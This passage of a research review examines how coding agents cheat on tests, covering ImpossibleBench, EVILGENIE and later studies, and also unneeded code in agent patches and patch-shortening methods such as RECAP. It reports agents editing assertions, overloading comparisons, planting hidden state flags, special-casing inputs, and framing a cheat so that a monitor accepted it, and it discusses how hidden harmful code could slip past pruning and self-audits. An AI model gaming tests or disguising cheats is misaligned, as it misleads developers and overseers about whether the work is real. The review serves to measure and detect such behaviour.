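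Environment repair also does not undo hacking that a model has already learned. Lu and colleagues took a model trained with the failed reasoning penalty and trained it for another 80 steps with environment repair. Successful hacks on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, because the repaired environments no longer rewarded them. On new tasks with the loopholes still open, the model hacked in 85.7% of its attempts.

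## What agents do when tests are writable, locked or hidden

The Qwen Team's rollouts could not show how much test tampering helps, because agents may tamper mainly on hard tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) avoids this problem by giving agents tasks whose tests no honest patch can pass and varying the agents' access to those tests.

### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

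ImpossibleBench takes ordinary coding tasks and makes their tests contradict the written description. In the one-off version, a language model changes the expected result of a single test. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range, and the altered test expects 3 for an input whose correct answer is 2. In the conflicting version, the model adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so the same call has to give two different results. A patch can pass only by violating the description or tampering with the tests, so an agent's pass rate measures how often it cheats.

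The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini ran the altered tests on the developer's fix and on the unchanged repository, and discarded any task that either one passed. They skipped this check for the contest problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

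By default, agents could read and edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times, and after each attempt they saw which tests had failed. The prompt's instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so agents had an alternative to cheating.

The study tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Sonnet 3.7 70%, Opus 4.1 54%, Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the contest problems. GPT-5 cheated on three of 103 (2.9%) in the one-off version.

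Agents cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. Gui found that models searched for known fixes mostly on the hardest tasks, but the two findings may be compatible. An agent that cannot solve the original task may never pass the other tests, so it has less opportunity to cheat on the false test.

### Locking and hiding the tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini compared three kinds of test access on the SWE-bench tasks. With writable tests, the agents cheated at the rates above. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes came from code written broadly enough to satisfy an unexpected test, but the agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. With read-only tests, performance on ordinary tasks recovered and test edits no longer worked, but agents could still cheat in their own code.

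Hiding the tests may reduce real fixes by less than the drop in pass rate suggests, because part of the drop may come from preventing cheating. Some agents also cheated on the ordinary tasks when they could see the tests. Two Claude models reviewed passing attempts from those runs, and most of the flagged attempts that the researchers examined by hand were real cheating.

Locking the tests helps more with some models than others. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests. A lock would cut Opus 4.1's cheating rate from 50% to roughly 10% if the model did not switch to another method, but an agent that finds the tests locked may well do so. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, so at least 42% of their cheating did not depend on editing tests. Both estimates rely on labels assigned by Claude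 Opus 4.

### What stricter instructions change

On the conflicting contest problems, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tried four prompts, which all banned test edits in capital letters. The loosest asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests, and the next left out the request to pass them. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either prompt. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape its code around that test. This prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% and o3's to 33%, with no significant effect on ordinary problems.

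Banning test edits was therefore not enough, because the agents also needed to know what to do when the tests and the description disagreed. Even so, instructions had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help reduced cheating much more in the OpenAI models than in Opus 4.1. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Allowing repeated attempts instead of a single submission raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

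### Four ways to pass a wrong test

Sonnet 3.7 edited a faulty test while fixing a scikit-learn function that copies objects. It wrote a correct fix, ran the tests and found one that wrongly expected two references to the same class to differ. It then deleted the word `not` from the assertion and said so in its summary. A ban on test edits would prevent this. A one-file limit would also reject the patch, since the fix and the test are in different files, but a two-file limit would not. The test edit would add little to a size penalty because it changes only one token, if comments don't count.

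*Overloading comparison operators.* A Django test required one value to equal two different strings. After five failed submissions of a correct solution, GPT-5 wrapped the value in a new class that compares equal to any string. The wrapper added about 15 lines, all outside the tests, so a test-edit ban would allow it. A file limit would allow it too, because the wrapper is next to the code the task required the agent to change. A size penalty would deduct something for the extra lines.

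*Recording state.* Another Django test required two fields to be unequal, then compared their order, then required them to be equal. OpenAI's o3 made the ordering comparison set a hidden flag that changed the result of the next equality check. Apart from comments, this added only four lines to the honest fix. A ban on editing tests or a limit on the number of files changed would not affect it, and a penalty on the size of the edit would be small.

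*Special-casing inputs.* The code checks for the exact input in the test and returns the expected answer. If a test wrongly says that 7 is not prime, two lines are enough:

`if x == 7:`
`    return False`

A test-edit ban and a file limit have no effect here either. A size penalty can even make the problem worse, because a special case may be shorter than a real fix.

Suppose a training task needs a 12-line fix, but its tests exercise the bug with only one input. Four rollouts produce the fix, four produce a two-line special case for that input, and all eight pass. The mean size is 7 lines and the standard deviation is 5, so the simple size penalty described earlier gives the special cases an advantage of +1 and the real fixes −1, however small the penalty coefficient is. Without the penalty, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

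When a task has a wrong test, honest patches fail and earn 0, so the penalty favours the shortest cheat among the patches that pass. Code that special-cases the test also counts as needed, because removing it makes a test fail.

Some cheats are as short as the honest code. In a Django task about database settings, Opus 4.1 first wrote a correct lookup that tried the new option name `database` before the outdated name `db`. When an incorrect test failed, it swapped the names. Both versions contain the same tokens in a different order, so a size penalty would be nearly the same for each. A monitoring model accepted the swap because the agent had described it as backward compatibility.

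### Three detectors on mostly solvable problems

ImpossibleBench does not show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. It also counts correcting a wrong test as cheating, though a developer who had not banned test edits might welcome the correction. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied mostly solvable tasks and compared three ways of detecting cheating.

The researchers used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, some test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. Nine problems had defective tests, for instance because they accepted only one of many valid answers. One problem requires any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but its tests accept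 only 20250126 and 1 for one input.

The table covers the other 145 problems. A heuristic solution works for many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, it might solve small cases properly and print 0 for large ones.

| Outcome (%) | Codex, GPT-5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI, 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Hardcoded test answers | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
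| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Deleted the tests after passing | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Hardcoding was much more common on the nine defective problems, where Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hardcode a valid answer that the tests happen to require than a wrong one.

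The first detector flagged any edit to the test files. It caught one case, in which Gemini changed the test script and removed its time limit. Gemini's solution was correct and also passed the original script. The detector also flagged five cases where Gemini deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. It missed all 13 hardcoded solutions on the two sets of problems. None of them involved a test edit, so a ban on test edits would not have stopped any wrong solution from passing on these tasks.

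The second detector flagged 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. It missed seven other cheats. Three of these had failed the visible tests, so they would have received no reward in training. The other four passed all the tests, but one was Gemini's correct solution and three were on defective problems. No hardcoded solution to a sound problem passed all the tests, but there were only four such attempts, so this is weak evidence. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the tests because the held-out cases were no more varied than the visible ones.

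The third detector was a language model that read the problem statement and the finished code. On 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5, used this way, missed two cheats and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses were on problems with an incorrect test case. GPT-5 did not see the tests, so code that deliberately matched a wrong answer could look like an honest mistake. The true number of misses may be higher, since people mainly checked submissions that a detector had flagged.

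Gabor and colleagues found the judge more effective than the held-out tests, but they used contest problems, which have short solutions and precise specifications. In ImpossibleBench, monitoring models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. This favours basing the reward on held-out tests when training on whole repositories, with a judge as an additional check.

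### Newer models and a different mix of cheats

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2025 rates are mainly of historical interest. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven newer models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the task description. The researchers told the agents to follow the description and not to change the test file, but also that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

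| Model | Attempts with cheating (%) | Attempts that edited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 0 |

Agents edited a test in only 27 of the 467 cheats, or 6%. In the rest, they changed their own code to fit the false test, which locking the test files would not have prevented. When Ozer and Nti told the agents, in one added sentence, to prioritize the description and report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Much of the original cheating therefore came from an instruction that did not specify which goal had priority.

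Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, although it had never cheated on the small Python ones. All of its cheats were on one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%. Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of the impossible tasks and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. These agents could edit the tests, but every cheat was a special case in the solution. None of the models passed a conflicting task, because a single special case cannot satisfy two contradictory tests.

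Developers' own tests point to some improvement. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a cheating rate on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt against cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a similar problem in security tasks rather than test edits. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

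*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on several coding benchmarks had generally increased with each new model until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, still found that frontier models were highly prone to cheating.

Training on exploitable tasks can teach a model to cheat even if it rarely did before. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation, also learned to cheat on the coding tasks, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded them for following the rules in conversation.

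## Which lines of an agent's patch are needed

A size penalty counts every added line equally, whether it repeats a check the program already makes or tests for the bug the agent just fixed. Goel and colleagues at Microsoft studied which parts of a patch could be left out. They took 7,660 resolved rollouts by 18 models, removed each part of each final patch in turn, and reran the tests. They did the same with developers' patches for comparison.

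### Removing one block at a time

All the models worked through GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of the patches, 6,728 solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The other 932 are for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, which mostly ask for new features. The method has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files, recording which step last wrote or deleted each line. The researchers dropped the 3.3% of SWE-bench Verified rollouts whose replay did not reproduce the submitted patch exactly.
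2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and two runs with at most one unchanged line between them form a single block. A new or deleted file is also one block.
3. Trace each block to the latest step that changed it. A language model then labels the purpose of that step, such as reproducing the bug, trying out an idea, writing the fix or revising it.
4. Put back the block's original lines, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the task's tests. If a test now fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.

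Necessity precision is the fraction of a patch's blocks that are needed. Goel and colleagues illustrate it with a function, `parse_date`, that should return `None` for empty text but raises an error. An agent's patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix, a renamed variable and a line of debug logging. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the necessity precision is 0.25. A patch with only the fix would score 1.

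SWE-bench's grader resets test files, so removing a test the agent added almost never changes the result. Goel and colleagues therefore report test edits separately and calculate their main metric, code necessity, from code blocks alone.

Code necessity has two weaknesses. A patch with a single code block scores 1 by definition, because removing the block restores the faulty program, and 56% of the agents' SWE-bench Verified patches have only one block. An agent that rewrites a whole function to correct one operator can also score 1, because the rewrite is one block and contains the fix. Code necessity therefore misses much of the over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured on single functions.

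The other weakness comes from removing blocks one at a time. If a patch makes the same necessary check in two places, removing either one makes no test fail, so both count as unneeded. The opposite error occurs when a patch adds a useless helper function and a useless call to it. Removing the helper alone breaks the call, so the helper may count as needed.

### Longer patches, similar code

Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are longer than developers' mostly because they include test files. The median model changes 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the ratio Luo and colleagues found in their survey of patch sizes. That ratio compares the agent's whole patch with only the developer's source patch, because SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately. Outside test files the ratio is 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86.

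The table breaks down the extra edits, which are the blocks in test files plus all other blocks the tests do not need. Code necessity is an average over patches.

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
| Extra edits that are documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |
| Code necessity, agents | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| Code necessity, developers | 0.864 | 0.785 |

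By this measure, agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models leave significantly less unneeded code than developers, four show no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, leave more. On DeepSWE, no model leaves significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and two leave more.

An average of 0.887 means that 11% of the code blocks in an average patch are unneeded, but the many single-block patches lower that percentage. When blocks from all patches are pooled, 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' are unneeded. Among patches with at least two blocks, agents average about 0.75 and developers 0.73.

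The differences between models are larger than the difference between agents and developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolve nearly the same share of tasks, but Sonnet leaves 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini leaves 1.23. The agent software matters much less. Goel and colleagues compared patches that the same models wrote in other coding agents, such as Claude Code, and found that average code necessity differed by less than 0.02.

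Patch size does not reliably predict these results. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol change about the same amount of code relative to developers, but their code necessity is 0.922 and 0.887. Goel and colleagues also checked which blocks lie outside every function that the developer changed. Block size predicted this no better than chance. A verdict of "unneeded" predicted it moderately well, though only 43% of the blocks flagged this way lay outside those functions. No person has yet checked whether a reviewer would want the flagged blocks removed.

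On SWE-bench Verified, code necessity is unrelated to the share of tasks a model resolves. On DeepSWE, models that resolve more tasks tend to have lower code necessity, with a rank correlation of −0.59. The stronger models may be writing more code than their features need, or handling cases the tests don't cover. The DeepSWE results cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers ran their additional behaviour checks only on SWE-bench Verified.

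All of these figures depend on the benchmark's tests, which have faults. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve. They found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch needs a function with that name only to pass the tests.

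OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce some of the developers' fixes or task descriptions from memory. A model that remembers the developer's fix tends to write a patch about as economical as the developer's, so the comparison on SWE-bench Verified may make the agents look more economical than they are. The similar result on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, makes it less likely that memory explains the whole result.

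### Behaviour that the tests do not check

A code block may do something the developer wanted even if the tests pass without it. For each such block, Goel and colleagues therefore had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran these scripts on three versions of the program: the agent's full patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, for instance by making it raise an error on a slightly different input.

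Under the stricter check, a block also counts as needed if it makes the program behave like the developer's version. The table covers the 3,559 agent blocks that the scripts could test.

| Behaviour of the developer's version | Share of blocks | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the agent's full patch | 35.5% | Needed |
| Matches the patch without the block | 44.6% | Unneeded |
| Mixed, or matches neither | 8.5% | Unneeded |
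| No difference found between the agent's two versions | 11.5% | Unneeded |

With this check, developers' code necessity rises from 0.864 to 0.970 and the agents' from 0.887 to 0.925, so the agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 behind. Twelve of the 18 models are now significantly below the developers, and none is above.

The stricter check favours the developers, however, because it uses their own patches as the standard. A developer's patch matches that standard automatically, so a block counts as needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour, whereas an agent's block also has to match what the developer wrote. Goel and colleagues also tried a rule that treats both sides equally by counting any block that changes behaviour as needed. Under that rule, the agents are slightly ahead again, at 0.978 to 0.970.

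So the ranking depends on how one judges untested behaviour that only the agent added. A maintainer might welcome a clearer error message for bad input but object to a function that now silently ignores such input. The 44.6% in the table matters more than the ranking for finding hidden additions. These 1,586 blocks change what the program does, the developer's fix does not make the same change, and the task's tests pass with or without them.

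### Debugging leftovers or part of the fix

The best way to reduce unneeded code depends partly on when agents write it. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the agent's search for a solution, in which code from failed ideas and temporary changes stays in the patch after a later edit makes the tests pass. In one example, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel by changing 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing. Only three of those lines were needed, and they matched the developer's fix.

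Goel and colleagues found that only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. Steps that wrote the fix account for 83%, and later revisions for 11%. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed would hardly have helped. Across 3,031 patches that agents kept editing after that point, the number of code blocks rose only from 7,269 to 7,419.

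The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In the SWE-bench patches that Mathai and colleagues trimmed, about half of the removed lines were in scripts for reproducing the bug, scripts of a kind that the Copilot agents nearly always deleted themselves. Some of the remaining difference may come from how the studies label code. If an agent's first attempt at a fix fails and stays in the patch, Mathai and colleagues would count it as a leftover, but Goel and colleagues' model could reasonably label it as part of writing the fix.

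If most unneeded code arises while the agent writes its fix, telling it to clean up after debugging will not remove much. Goel and colleagues recommend deleting unneeded blocks from example rollouts before using them for supervised training. How those blocks are identified matters, because more than a third of the blocks they probed were unneeded according to the tests but matched the developer's behaviour. Deleting those would teach a model to leave out parts of the fix that the tests don't check.

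If code necessity were used directly as a training reward, a model could also raise its reward by replacing everything between two small edits to merge them into one large block, because a patch with one code block always scores 1. The reward would need units smaller than blocks or a separate limit on size.

### The value of tests that agents add

Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified are tests, and 81.5% of the agents' patches there edit a test file. To find out whether these tests are useful, Goel and colleagues put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code of 271 tasks, for example by changing a constant or deleting a statement. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the tests that grade the task. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the grading tests missed.

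These figures show that the added tests can protect a fix from later mistakes, but not that they would reveal a mistake in the fix itself. The agent wrote all its tests after the last needed code edit in about half of the patches with test edits, and saw a test fail before the fix and pass afterwards in only 8.7%. An agent that writes a test to match finished code can include a mistake in that code as expected behavior. Every patch in this study had resolved its task, but many rollouts in training fail.

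Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that a set of tests can fail on the faulty program, pass with the reference patch and still accept a wrong patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, gives an example of a weak test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming email. The model chose a case in which all the messages had already been seen, so the correct result was 0. The test still passed after the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

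Writing new test files does not seem to help agents solve many more tasks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it resolved 359 tasks, the same number as before, and produced 20% more output. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any, it resolved 304 tasks instead of 317 and read about half as many tokens. None of the differences in tasks resolved was statistically significant, though the results for Kimi don't rule out a loss of up to six percentage points.

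But developers also want tests as part of the finished work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four project maintainers review agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected developers' original patches, METR found that they would have merged only about half of the agents' patches. The standard was generous because METR had told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a patch.

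A size penalty on the whole patch would discourage agents from writing tests, since 60% of the lines that agents change on SWE-bench Verified are in test files. Suppose eight rollouts all make the same correct ten-line fix, and four of them also add 15 lines of tests. With the simple size penalty under GRPO, the four with tests get an advantage of −1 and the four without get +1. The added tests can't offset the penalty, because the grader ignores them. A ban on all test edits would prohibit these tests outright.

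A narrower rule could protect existing tests, let the agent add new ones and leave those out of the size count. It would need a careful definition of a test file. Goel and colleagues' definition includes `conftest.py`, a configuration file for the test runner pytest, so exempting every file it covers would let an agent tamper with the runner without a size penalty.

### Self-audit and test-based pruning

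Developers could also remove unneeded code after the agent has finished, without the tests that grade a benchmark task. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Verified.

In the self-audit, a model receives its own finished patch, justifies each block and drops those it cannot justify. For a few models, a closely related model did the audit instead. In test-based pruning, a program goes through the blocks one at a time, removes each one, reruns the tests that the agent wrote and leaves the block out if they still pass. A second version also requires the repository's existing tests to pass.

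Precision in this table is the share of dropped code blocks that were unneeded under the stricter check. Recall is the share of unneeded code blocks that the method dropped.

| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Still resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning, agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning, agent's and existing tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

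The self-audit misses most of the unneeded code but rarely breaks a patch. Pruning finds about twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removes are needed. Most of these needed blocks implement behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests exercise.

The last column understates the risk of pruning. Pruning never removes a patch's only code block, so it could not change 1,468 of the 2,495 patches. The failures must therefore come from the other 1,027, and the better version broke roughly a quarter of those. Pruning also works only when the agent has left a test command that runs on its own and passes repeatedly, and fewer than four in ten patches had one.

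Dropping a block only when both methods agree raises precision to 67.7%, only slightly above the self-audit's, and lowers recall to 27.1%. When Goel and colleagues pruned with the stricter check instead, they removed 99.5% of the unneeded blocks and every patch still passed that check. So the search procedure works well, and weak tests cause most of the errors. The stricter check needs the developer's patch, which exists for training tasks but not for new work.

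Mathai and colleagues report a much safer pruning method. It first tries to remove everything the agent edited between two test runs, then whole files, then single edits. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut 20.0% of the changed lines in existing files, and 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden tests. It altered only about 93 of the 330 patches, so it broke roughly 3% of the ones it changed.

Two differences probably explain part of the gap. Mathai and colleagues never split a single edit command, so they remove code in larger pieces and leave more of it in place. They also checked results only with tests that fail before the fix, and those tests would not detect damage to features that already worked. On Linux kernel bugs, they too found that models are poor at shrinking their own patches. Depending on the setting, 4% to 45% of attempts were unusable, for instance because the bug came back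 or the patch grew longer.

### What this could reveal about hidden additions

Goel and colleagues did not plant harmful code in any patch, so we can only infer how well their method would find it. It should flag a hidden addition that forms its own code block and that no test depends on. For example, an agent might fix a date function and, 30 lines further down, add code that sends the user's settings to an outside server. The method should flag that second block because all the tests still pass without it.

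The harmful block would be hard to find among the many flagged blocks, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The tests alone flag about a quarter of the agents' code blocks and a third of the developers'. The behaviour scripts would narrow the search to blocks that change the program in a way the developer's fix does not, but that still leaves about one block for every four patches. A script would also have to trigger the harmful behaviour, which is unlikely if that behaviour depends on a particular date or user name.

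Pruning might delete such a block without anyone noticing it, or it might keep the block because an agent that adds unrequested code often tests that code too. In a simulation covering nearly all the SWE-bench Verified patches, the agents' own tests prevented the removal of 617 of 2,717 unneeded blocks. A self-audit is also a weak safeguard, because a model that has learned to add a harmful line may also have learned to justify it.

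The method would miss a hidden addition in the same block as the fix, since removing the block also removes the fix and makes a test fail. An addition can be hidden this way without the agent intending it, because two changes separated by a single unchanged line count as one block, as does everything in a new file. Reverting smaller pieces, such as single statements or arguments, would separate some of these cases but require many more test runs. It would not help with poisoned tests, which fail when the harmful code is removed.

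## What smaller patches cost in lost fixes and refactoring

Shortening a patch can remove part of the fix, and an agent trained to make short edits may avoid work that needs long ones. The best evidence on lost fixes in patches to whole repositories comes from Luo and colleagues, who released RECAP, a patch-shortening system, in August 2026. The evidence is less direct for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour.

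### Stronger systems write longer patches

Luo and colleagues first surveyed 28 repair systems from the November 2025 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, comparing each successful patch with the developer's patch for the same task. On average, every system changed more lines than the developers. The median system changed 122% more lines, edited 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Some of the extra lines were in tests and scripts for reproducing bugs. Four systems averaged more than eleven times the developers' line count, and each left such files in at least 136 successful patches.

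The researchers then grouped the systems by design.

| Group of systems | Extra changed lines compared with developers |
|---|---|
| Prompt explicitly asks for small patches | +209% |
| Prompt asks only indirectly | +50% |
| Prompt does not mention size | +191% |
| Revise their patches repeatedly | +406% |
| Do not revise repeatedly | +96% |
| The 12 that resolve the most tasks | +223% |
| The 12 that resolve the fewest | +118% |

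Systems explicitly asked for small patches did not write smaller ones, and more capable designs wrote larger ones. Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causes. A developer may add such a request because the system writes long patches, and the groups also differ in models and tools. The averages must also leave out some extreme cases, because one of the 12 strongest systems alone averaged +15,143%.

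Zhu and colleagues gave the same models the same bugs with and without a request to preserve the code. The request shortened the repairs, but those bugs were in single functions. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend that teams using repository agents run the agent on the same tasks with and without such an instruction, and record both the test results and the reviewers' reasons for accepting or rejecting each patch.

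The repair agent in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) failed more often when its patches were longer, but task difficulty may explain this. It resolved 81.7% of tasks when its patch changed one to four lines, but only 41.7% when it changed more than 100. Hard tasks tend to need longer patches and also fail more often, and patch size no longer had a significant effect once the analysis adjusted for how often other systems solved each task. Forcing the agent to write less would therefore not necessarily have resolved more tasks.

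### A second model that shortens the patch

RECAP leaves the repair system unchanged and adds a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 after it. This model receives the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch, and writes a more concise patch. Luo and colleagues reason that a fairly small model can do this because improving an existing patch is easier than finding a fix.

RECAP trained its model on 5,540 examples. For most of them, a larger model made a developer's concise patch longer, for example by adding needless helper functions, and RECAP's model learned to recover the original. Another 533 examples pair a commit (a set of changes saved together) that contains both a fix and other work with one that contains only the fix. In 328 examples, the right answer is to leave the patch alone, which discourages the model from shortening every patch it receives.

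RECAP has three modes. It can shorten every patch, let a language model decide which patches are safe to shorten, or run tests and keep the original whenever the shorter version fails. Luo and colleagues tried all three on patches from four repair systems and compared them with four alternatives:

- Claude 4.5 Sonnet received the same input as RECAP's model and a prompt to shorten the patch.
- Atomizer untangles commits, meaning that it separates a mixed set of changes by purpose.
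- AdaPatcher and PRepair, both designed for small edits to single functions, wrote their own patches from the issue and the code.

The table shows how many resolved tasks each method gained or lost, with each system's original total out of 500 in brackets. The last column compares the average number of changed lines with that of the developers' patches. Before shortening, the systems' patches changed 242% more lines on average.

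| Method | Agentless (254) | Moatless (354) | SWE-agent (333) | OpenHands (359) | Changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −39 | −44 | −30 | −29 | +18% |
| Atomizer | −160 | −202 | −217 | −195 | +294% |
| AdaPatcher | −50 | −89 | −62 | −83 | +106% |
| PRepair | −49 | −102 | −78 | −95 | +156% |
| RECAP, every patch | +4 | −4 | +24 | +4 | +4% |
| RECAP, model decides | +11 | −6 | +22 | +6 | +10% |
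| RECAP, tests decide | +26 | +24 | +42 | +23 | +19% |

Each system lost 29 to 44 fixes with prompting and 49 to 217 with the other alternatives. When RECAP shortened every patch, it lost at most four fixes and brought the average patch size close to that of the developers' patches.

The gains in the last row are misleading. In that mode, RECAP chooses between the original patch and the shorter one using the benchmark's grading tests, which developers don't have for new work. It effectively gets two attempts at each task and keeps whichever passes.

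The figures for shortening every patch are closer to ordinary use, but they combine gains and losses. RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, or about 7%, and turned 121 failing patches into working ones. Luo and colleagues take the recovered fixes as evidence that unnecessary edits had caused failures. A second model, reading the issue afresh, may instead have corrected some of the first model's mistakes. In that case, the gains come from a second attempt at the repair and are weak evidence about the effect of patch length.

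### Why the alternatives lose fixes

Atomizer sorts changes by purpose but does not ensure that the part it labels as the fix works on its own. If the fix calls a new helper function and Atomizer classifies that function as refactoring, the extracted patch fails. Atomizer also increased the average size of SWE-agent's patches, from +691% to +933%.

AdaPatcher and PRepair had to solve each task without the finished patch, using methods that assume the necessary change lies within one function. Their losses reflect weaker repair ability at least as much as the limit on edit size.

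Prompting is the fairest comparison, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the same information as RECAP's model. Claude shortened the patches drastically, which shows that a model can reduce a repository patch on request, but the four systems lost 142 of their 1,300 fixes, or 11%. After the self-audits by Goel and colleagues, 98% of patches still worked. The model in those audits could only drop whole blocks, so it had fewer ways to break a patch than a model that can rewrite all of it.

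RECAP's training shows how easily a model learns to cut too much. After supervised training alone, its model resolved an average of 276 tasks per repair system, down from 293 before any training. A second stage, which used DPO on pairs of patches, raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues say this stage taught restraint by presenting overly aggressive cuts as bad examples, but by their own description the rejected patches were longer than the developer's. A simpler explanation is that the preferred patch in each pair was a known correct fix, while the rejected one may have been wrong.

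All of these experiments shorten or replace a patch after the repair system has finished. No published study appears to have measured how many repository fixes are lost when the repair model itself is trained with a size penalty.

### Work that needs a large edit

Refactoring should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the existing tests usually pass before the agent has done anything. With a size penalty, an empty patch then gets the highest reward. A refactoring task therefore needs another check that the restructuring took place.

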